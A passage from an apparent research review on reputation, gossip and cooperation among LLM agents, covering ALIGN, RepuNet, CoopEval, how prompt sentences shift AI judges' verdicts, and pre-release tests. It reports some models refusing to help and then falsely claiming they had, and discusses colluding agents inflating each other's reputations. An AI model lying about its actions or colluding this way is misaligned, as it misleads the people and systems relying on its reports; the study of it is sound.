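| o4-mini | reasoning | 0% | 98% |

Every model cooperated far more when there was gossip. The lower averages are uncertain, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points, but the gain is too large for chance to explain the overall pattern.

The form of the messages also affected cooperation. When agents could send only a 0 or a 1 and had not agreed on what the numbers meant, cooperation fell sharply for most models. Several models still cooperated less than they did with full messages, even after the researchers told them that 1 was positive. The standard theory needs only a good or bad label, but it assumes that everyone already understands the label and acts on it. These agents had to work out what the label meant and how to respond to it during the game, and a sentence of praise or criticism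 helped them do so.

The researchers also helped the agents by describing, in the prompts for the main experiments, two methods that game theorists use to find stable strategies. Without these descriptions, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini still cooperated perfectly, but Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi-K2-Instruct cooperated less. Gossip alone may therefore increase cooperation less for some models than the table suggests.

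### Agents that choose their partners

In ALIGN, an agent can refuse a partner but can't avoid meeting it. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system that lets agents choose their partners. After every encounter, each agent writes a short description of its partner, for example that he puts his own interests first, and adds a score from −1 to 1. It also assesses itself. Agents that are satisfied or dissatisfied may gossip, and listeners revise their own descriptions. Each agent then decides whether to keep its link to the partner. An agent can drop someone it has already met because of gossip, but it must meet a stranger before it can form a link.

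RepuNet leaves both judging conduct and updating scores to the language model, with no fixed rule or formula. Ren and colleagues tested it in a prisoner's dilemma, a game about sharing resources and an investment game. Agents without RepuNet exploited one another until cooperation collapsed, but cooperation lasted among agents that used it. In that group, well-regarded agents formed tight clusters and cut off those who exploited others. Removing any part of the system reduced cooperation.

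Losing a link is a harsher penalty than losing one donation. An agent with a bad reputation in the donation game can recover by helping the next good person it meets, but in RepuNet it may no longer meet anyone good. Mistaken reputations could therefore last longer in RepuNet.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* objects that RepuNet's population included altruistic agents from the start, so reputation may not fully explain the cooperation. It also objects that in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes's study of cooperation over successive generations, the agents had central access to information about others' interactions and played a limited number of rounds. A purely selfish player who knows which round is the last will refuse to help in that round, so it has no reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the first. If agents cooperate under those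 conditions, they do so for some reason other than self-interest, perhaps because their training makes them inclined to help. Their cooperation therefore can't show that reputation would restrain an agent without that inclination.

### When agents see the record but no verdict

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable result for reputation. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a public-goods game and a pricing game in which each player gains by undercutting the other. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points and compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. On their scale, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

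| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| Single game, nothing added | 0.07 |
| New partner each round, with the partner's history | 0.32 |
| The same, with the histories of the partner's past partners | 0.23 |
| Same partner each round | 0.59 |
| Mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 |

In theory, simple strategies can sustain cooperation under all of these arrangements. The third row is especially surprising because the agents did slightly worse with longer histories, which contain the information needed to recognise a justified defection. The difference is small enough that it may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the agents made good use of the extra history.

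Tewolde and colleagues also found that reputation worked better when each game was more likely to end soon. In theory, this should have made a good reputation less valuable, so the agents don't seem to have cooperated for the reason the theory gives. In the public-goods and pricing games, the models other than Gemini made the selfish choice in 50 to 100 per cent of their first moves, so their partners soon read unfavourable histories.

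ALIGN's agents may have done better than CoopEval's because the recipient of each act praised or criticised the donor, which also showed everyone what behaviour the group expected. CoopEval's agents saw what a partner had done in the last three rounds and had to judge the partner for themselves. But the studies also used different models and games, and CoopEval mixed models in one population, while each figure for ALIGN comes from agents running on one model. A fair test would compare the same game with and without the recipients' verdicts.

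If verdicts make the difference, agents may need more than a common record of acts. A registry that stores what each agent did and leaves the interpretation to its readers gives agents roughly what CoopEval's agents had. The registry might also need to publish a rule for judging those acts, or at least an example of how to apply it.

### Reasoning models and chat models

When gossip made cooperation worthwhile in ALIGN, the chat and reasoning models were about equally cooperative, averaging 87 and 85 per cent respectively. They differed when cooperation was not worthwhile. Without gossip, the reasoning models never helped, while two of the chat models sometimes did. When the number of rounds was known, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, but some chat models went on helping.

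The explanation in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* is that reasoning models work out what is in their interest. In their written reflections, cooperative agents mentioned reputation, trust and later rewards, while uncooperative ones focused mainly on the immediate loss. Reasoning models also tended to criticise defectors, whereas chat models mostly commented on them neutrally. In donation-game terms, a chat model that helps without an incentive behaves somewhat like an unconditional cooperator. A reasoning model behaves more like a discriminator, but only as long as discriminating is in its interest.

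The contrast between models that reason and models that don't may already be out of date. In CoopEval's single games, the newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train all their models on written reasoning, including those that answer directly. Both studies told the agents to pursue their own gain. An assistant with ordinary instructions might be more generous, or it might pursue its user's gain just as single-mindedly.

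### What the agents' behaviour says about people

AI agents differ from people in ways that affect reputation. Ren and colleagues found that their agents preferred to share good news about others, while people lean towards bad news. ALIGN's reasoning models readily criticised agents who refused to cooperate, while people often withhold judgement when the one turned down has a bad reputation. In an earlier experiment cited by Tewolde and colleagues, people gave more when a third party would repay them than when the recipient would. Tewolde and colleagues' own agents did the opposite, cooperating much more with a partner they would meet again, though the two studies used different games.

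CoopEval's agents resemble people in one way. People often judge others by what they did and ignore whom they did it to, and the agents did no better when they had information about both. But the causes could differ, such as limited memory in people and difficulty with long prompts in models. AI-only experiments are good evidence about markets in which agents trade with each other. They can also suggest what to test in people, such as whether a written reason works better than a score, but they can't replace those tests.

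### Lies, false praise and collusion

An agent that benefits from a good reputation has a reason to obtain one without earning it. ALIGN added a greedy agent that always refused to cooperate and never posted a message. The others soon cooperated with it much less than with one another, and the reasoning models criticised it in 92 per cent of encounters. This is a fairly easy test, since the greedy agent did not try to hide what it did.

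Lying is harder to deal with. Agents in ALIGN could post false messages, and some praised donors who had refused to help or criticised donors who had helped, but cooperation remained high for most models. In another test, donors could also report on their own actions. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner always cooperated and told the truth, while o4-mini cooperated 94 per cent of the time and was truthful in 97 per cent of its reports. Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes refused to help and then claimed they had helped, which eventually lowered their own earnings.

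The honest agents had a practical reason to be honest, because the recipient could contradict them. Their reflections mention the risk of punishment through the recipient's gossip. But a donor and recipient who colluded could report donations that never happened, with no other witness to contradict them. None of these studies gives a group of agents the aim of inflating one another's reputations.

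With a shared stern-judging record, a defector has to deceive the judge about four times in five to come out ahead. This is difficult for a lone liar who meets random partners, but much easier for agents that can choose their partners, as in RepuNet, because they can arrange most of their recorded exchanges with accomplices and refuse everyone else. A registry could make this harder by counting repeated praise from the same source only once and treating agents with the same owner as one source.

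## Can developers choose the rule an AI judge applies, and which should they choose?

A developer can try to change the rule a model applies by adding an instruction to the prompt. Pires and colleagues did this with four models, adding one sentence at a time to their stories about donors and recipients. The verdicts often changed, but not always in the expected direction.

### Four added sentences

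Pires and colleagues gave each sentence a name:

- Empathising: think about what you would have done in the donor's place.
- Universalisation: think about what would happen to cooperation if everybody judged by your reasoning.
- Signalling: think about whether your opinion clearly rewards cooperative behaviour and discourages the opposite.
- Motivation: bear in mind that your opinion can affect whether others help in future, and that the goal is to maximise cooperation.

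The table shows how often each model approved of a donor who met a bad recipient. The first number in each cell is for donors who helped, and the second is for donors who refused.

| Added sentence | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62, 0.70 | 0.61, 0.01 | 1.00, 0.53 | 1.00, 0.21 |
| Empathising | 0.61, 0.68 | 0.31, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.84 | 1.00, 0.14 |
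| Universalisation | 0.47, 0.43 | 0.01, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.47 | 1.00, 0.15 |
| Signalling | 0.64, 0.30 | 0.32, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.37 | 1.00, 0.15 |
| Motivation | 0.87, 0.44 | 0.83, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.48 | 1.00, 0.15 |

Empathising had opposite effects on two of the models. Phi-4 excused many more refusals and so moved towards simple standing. Llama moved towards shunning and became harsher on everyone. Its approval of donors who helped a *good* person fell from 85 per cent to less than half. Qwen moved slightly towards image scoring. Gemini's numbers hardly changed, although Pires and colleagues describe it as moving towards shunning.

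Adding the universalisation sentence moved Gemini towards shunning, and Phi-4 and Qwen slightly towards image scoring. Llama began to judge almost everybody bad, including 98 per cent of donors who helped a good person. If a community with a shared record adopted Llama's rule, discriminators would help almost nobody, and only about 1 per cent of them would be in good standing. Pires and colleagues call this a possible vulnerability. It is worrying because a developer might add such a sentence to make a model fairer.

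Signalling made all four models less willing to excuse refusals, which is unsurprising because the sentence comes close to describing image scoring. But Llama also approved of fewer donors who helped, so it rewarded cooperation less often.

Motivation moved every model towards image scoring, and it moved Gemini the most. Qwen's rule changed little with any of the sentences, so a developer could rely on it but would find it hard to change.

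### Why asking for more cooperation can reduce it

With a shared record, image scoring sustains far less cooperation than stern judging does. But the models' response makes sense for a single verdict, because Ana has a reason to help Ben if she gains a good reputation by helping and loses it by refusing. The damage appears only over many rounds, as unconditional cooperators replace discriminators.

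With Gemini's ordinary prompt and b = 5, discriminators with a shared record always earn at least as much as unconditional cooperators. Adding the motivation sentence, which asks for more cooperation, makes this true only while discriminators make up less than 48 per cent of the population, and so removes a protection that cooperation had.

When opinions are private, the same sentence makes defectors easier to recognise. In a population of discriminators, the share in good standing would rise from 64 to 78 per cent, while a lone defector's chance of being in good standing would fall from 27 to 16 per cent. These figures, like those for the shared record, come from the published equations with strategies held fixed.

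Empathising, which doesn't mention cooperation, would help Phi-4 with a shared record. Discriminators would then earn at least as much as unconditional cooperators at any share of the population, instead of only below 44 per cent.

Pires and colleagues suggest that motivation and signalling had more consistent effects because an explicit goal helps a model organise its reasoning, as writing out the steps does. But they told the models to answer with a single word, which left the models little room to work out what would happen to a population. The test is worth repeating with models that reason at length before answering.

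### Telling a model that some refusals are justified

Wei and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more guidance in the three-player pot game. In one prompt, they summarised what the leading eight have in common: people should help good recipients, and a good person may refuse a bad one. In another, they described the goal as sustaining cooperation and deterring free riders, and added that refusing to help someone with a bad reputation can be acceptable if it is meant to deter exploitation.

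Both prompts made the models more likely to approve of withholding, and less likely to approve of contributing, when the other two players were bad. The motivation sentence had the opposite effect on the older models, although it also named cooperation as the goal. The studies used different models and games, but their prompts were also worded differently. Wei and colleagues explained that a refusal can serve the goal, which Pires and colleagues did not.

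But the models only occasionally approved when a good player withheld because exactly one partner was bad. This is the "one bad, halt" part of the maxim, and without it free riders can spread. The result was similar when Wei and colleagues called the actions "cooperate" and "defect" instead of X and Y.

This is weak evidence that the models can't apply the maxim, because neither prompt stated it. The summary of the leading eight covers only a single recipient. With one good partner and one bad, it supports either verdict, since withholding hurts someone who deserves help and punishes someone who doesn't. Wei and colleagues say the intuitive way to extend the principle would be to withhold only when all the partners are bad. They also presented the summary as non-binding and told the models that no single reason should settle the verdict, which discourages the models from applying any fixed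 rule.

A developer could state the required verdict for every situation. Alternatively, the language model could read the account and identify what the donor did and to whom, and ordinary software could then look up the verdict in a table. A new version of the model could still misread a case, but it couldn't change the rule. The drawback is that the table would treat requests for food and for a small favour alike unless the developer added separate entries for them.

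### The rule depends on who shares the verdict

No single rule works best both when people share one record and when they hold private opinions, so a developer choosing a rule needs to know how the verdicts will circulate. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) shows that the stability of cooperation depends on how closely people's opinions are correlated.

Suppose Carla watches Ana decide whether to help Ben, in a population of discriminators. Let p be the probability that Carla thinks Ben is good. Under stern judging, helping him improves Ana's reputation with Carla if Carla thinks well of him and damages it if she doesn't. With b = 5, c = 1 and 2 per cent of verdicts wrong, helping pays if

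4.8p − 4.8(1 − p) > 1

which means that p must be above about 60 per cent. Ana therefore does best as a discriminator only if p is above 60 per cent when she thinks well of Ben and below 60 per cent when she thinks badly of him. If opinions are independent, her own opinion gives her no information about Carla's. She should then either help everyone or refuse everyone. Murase and Hilbe prove that no cooperative rule of this kind is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent.

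Under simple standing, if Carla thinks Ben is bad, she approves of Ana whether Ana helps him or refuses. The condition becomes 4.8p > 1, so Ana does better by helping if p is above 21 per cent. When Ana thinks Ben is bad, refusing is her better choice only if Carla agrees with her at least 79 per cent of the time. Under image scoring, Ana does better by helping whatever Carla thinks of Ben, so she gains nothing by refusing people she thinks are bad.

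Recommending stern rules for shared opinions and lenient ones for private opinions is too simple. By Murase and Hilbe's equations, a population of discriminators using stern judging becomes stable at a gossip duration of only 0.11, while one using simple standing does so at about 1.5. But stability doesn't guarantee much cooperation. At 0.11, only 56 per cent of the stern-judging population would be in good standing.

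Murase and Hilbe also consider only newcomers who act differently, not newcomers who judge differently. A mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators might last where discriminators alone would not, but it is unknown whether the mixture is stable against a wider range of strategies.

### Cooperation or the community's own standards?

If the aim is to maximise cooperation, stern judging is the better choice when the record is accurate and shared. A strong argument for this aim is that every refusal in the example loses a joint gain of 4, even when the recipient is a defector, so a refusal is worthwhile only if it makes people behave better later. The aim also gives developers a number to improve. But that number depends on the value of help, the error rate and the amount of gossip. Developers may have to guess these, and they can differ between users of one platform.

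Developers could instead match the standards of the community that will use the system. Pires and colleagues point out that models acquire their rules as a by-product of training, and that people from different cultures had no part in designing them. Following local standards would address this objection, and users might accept the judge's verdicts more readily.

The theory requires a rule that approves of justified defection, but the people Yamamoto and colleagues studied withheld judgement on it. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* suggests that this conflict may be smaller than it looks. In the paper's experiment, which used good, neutral and bad reputations, helping always raised the donor's reputation by one level. Refusing generally lowered it by one level, but refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged. Ana would therefore keep her good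 reputation after refusing Ben, even though nobody approved of the refusal.

### When the judge says nothing

An AI judge could also decline to judge cases that divide people. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposes a rule called Staying, under which a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps her reputation whether she helps or refuses.

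With a shared record and 1 per cent errors, Staying would leave 98 per cent of a population of discriminators in good standing, while a lone defector would be in good standing only 1 per cent of the time. Defectors also couldn't regain good standing by refusing one another, which they can do under simple standing. These calculations assume that no error can enter the record when the judge gives no verdict. But an unconditional cooperator would earn only 0.02 less than a discriminator, the same margin as under simple standing, so unconditional cooperators could still spread by chance.

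With private opinions, only 34 per cent of discriminators would be in good standing under Staying. If observers instead give credit for helping a bad person and abstain from judging only when the donor refuses to help one, the figure rises to 87 per cent, while a lone defector's stays at 1 per cent. This is a two-level version of what people did in the three-level experiment. It still isn't safe, because an unconditional cooperator would earn 0.43 more than the discriminators around her.

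These results depend on what the platform does when the judge abstains. Abstaining protects Ana if the platform keeps her old reputation, but it hurts her almost as much as a bad verdict if the platform changes her reputation to "unrated" and strangers avoid unrated people.

### How lenient should the judge be?

The case for leniency starts with the unequal harm that mistakes do. If an AI judge wrongly calls Ben bad, he can lose help worth 5 to him, whereas a donor wastes 1 if it wrongly calls him good. A developer who looks only at the next exchange should therefore prefer a judge that errs by calling people good, but defectors may multiply if it does so often.

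Leniency can also backfire when each observer applies it separately. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* reports simulations in which players gave a good verdict in 5 per cent of the cases where their rule required a bad one. They used the leading-eight rule that differs from simple standing only in condemning a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient. In a population with equal numbers of discriminators, unconditional cooperators and defectors, discriminators' opinions of defectors were good 13.9 per cent of the time, up from 7.5 per cent without the leniency. But their opinions of one another were also bad more often, rising from 11.6 to 12.5 per cent. If Carla privately forgives Ben, but Ana still thinks he is bad and refuses to help him, Carla will think badly of Ana for refusing someone good.

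When the players could change strategies, this leniency raised the share of defectors from 66 to 79 per cent. Players who kept their bad opinion of someone but occasionally helped them anyway did much less damage, because everyone could see the help and it caused no new disagreement. Under another of the leading eight rules, a little generosity of this kind even increased cooperation.

An AI judge with a shared record can avoid the disagreement by publishing the same lenient verdict to everyone. It can also leave a bad verdict in place but suggest that people give Ben another chance. Wei and colleagues similarly recommend fair second chances and limits on false accusations, so that a community with many bad reputations can recover.

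How lenient a community can be without losing cooperation depends on how valuable cooperation is. *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (2025) found that relaxed standards for judging a group kept reputations stable but did not support cooperation when payoffs were low, whereas moderate standards did. As payoffs rose, populations tended to adopt more relaxed standards. A developer can therefore be more lenient where helping takes little effort and brings a large benefit, but should be careful about excusing people who refuse to help someone with a good reputation, which GPT-4o did too often.

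### Kindness to outcasts

Many people would object to a rule that, like stern judging, condemns Ana for helping Ben.

Theorists also disagree about whether punishing good people for helping bad ones supports cooperation. Pires and colleagues' model favours stern judging, but *The Other Side of the Coin* (2024) concludes that rules that punish such help can let cheaters destroy cooperation, while more generous rules can preserve it. It also describes an earlier model in which the way such help was judged hardly affected cooperation. The paper's own result assumes that people don't hold private opinions and that three processes run at very different speeds, and it acknowledges that both assumptions are significant.

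The leading eight include rules that approve of helping a bad recipient, so a developer can get a stable rule without condemning such help. With a shared record, the drawback of approving it is a smaller margin against unconditional cooperators. A rule that condemned half of all acts of help to bad people and always excused refusals to help them would have a margin of about 0.07, compared with 0.02 for simple standing and 0.11 for stern judging.

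An AI judge that matched a community's standards would not always protect kindness. Participants in the Japanese experiments approved of kindness, but *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* notes that people sometimes punish those who are kind to someone of bad standing. If an AI judge copied a community that does this, it would punish such kindness more consistently than the community's members do.

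### Cooperation at an outsider's expense

The cooperation index counts every donation as a success. This makes sense in the donation game, where an exchange affects only the donor and recipient. But two companies can also cooperate by keeping prices high, which makes their customers pay more. A judge that rewarded each company for helping the other would increase cooperation and make customers worse off.

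Outsiders can also lose help when people who help them are judged badly for it. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of research on why people sometimes think badly of helpers, reports that observers may judge someone more negatively for helping a group they don't belong to. In one study it covers, US residents generally thought worse of people who helped strangers instead of family. A system that learned its standards from such judgements could mark people down for being kind to outsiders.

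The same division can arise without prejudice. Schmid and colleagues explain that private judgements can split a population into groups with little or no cooperation between them. Members of each group may think well of one another and badly of everyone else, so a developer who measured cooperation only within groups would miss the division.

These objections favour giving credit for helping anyone unless the help harms a third party, disapproving of refusals to help good people, and leaving a donor's reputation unchanged when she refuses to help someone bad. This rule protects kindness and is close to what people do in the experiments. Stern judging offers more protection against unconditional cooperators, but it damages the reputation of anyone who helps a person wrongly recorded as bad. If opinions remain private, a developer may achieve more by helping people share reliable information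 than by refining the rule.

### What to test before release

Pires and colleagues propose their method as a benchmark for AI developers. A developer could adapt it by replacing the stories with realistic cases from the platform and measuring the approval rate for each combination of act and recipient. The cases should also vary the donor's reputation. If requests go to groups, some cases should involve groups with exactly one bad member.

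The number of cases matters because small differences can change the outcome. If a model excuses 5 per cent of refusals to help good people, 1,000 independent cases would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. A thousand variations on five templates would be less informative, because the model may respond the same way to every variation on a template.

The developer should then vary the names, gender, region, wording and stakes in the cases, and report the worst results as well as the average. Pires and colleagues used the variation between subsets of this kind to estimate a range of likely rules for each model, then calculated cooperation at the edges of that range. Cooperation varied widely across the range for GPT-4o and Grok 2, but little for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The cases should also include recipients from outside the community, since a good average could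 hide consistently harsh verdicts on people who help outsiders.

The developer should count abstentions separately for each situation and check what the platform records when the model gives no usable answer.

The developer could also test the judge by repeating the cases with harmless additions to the prompt, including the four sentences that Pires and colleagues used. Given how Llama responded to universalisation, the developer should run this test before release and again whenever the prompt or model changes.

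The developer could test agreement by giving the system Ana's, Ben's and a bystander's accounts of the same refusal. If the verdict changes with the narrator, people who consult the system separately will form different opinions. The developer could also ask pairs of users what they think of the same people. Their answers would show how often one user thinks someone is good when the other agrees, and how often one does when the other thinks that person is bad. Murase and Hilbe's conditions use these two probabilities.

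A simulation can then use the measured verdicts and error rates, with several plausible values of b and c and with shared, private and partly shared opinions. Some runs should start with mostly bad reputations to see whether the community recovers. Others should follow a good person who is wrongly judged bad and count how many times she is refused help before she regains her reputation.

Members of the community should judge the same cases as the AI system, with the option of giving no opinion, so that the developer can see where the system departs from their standards. A small trial should then show members the system's verdicts and record whom they choose to help, because the developer can't tell from the verdicts alone how many people would follow them.
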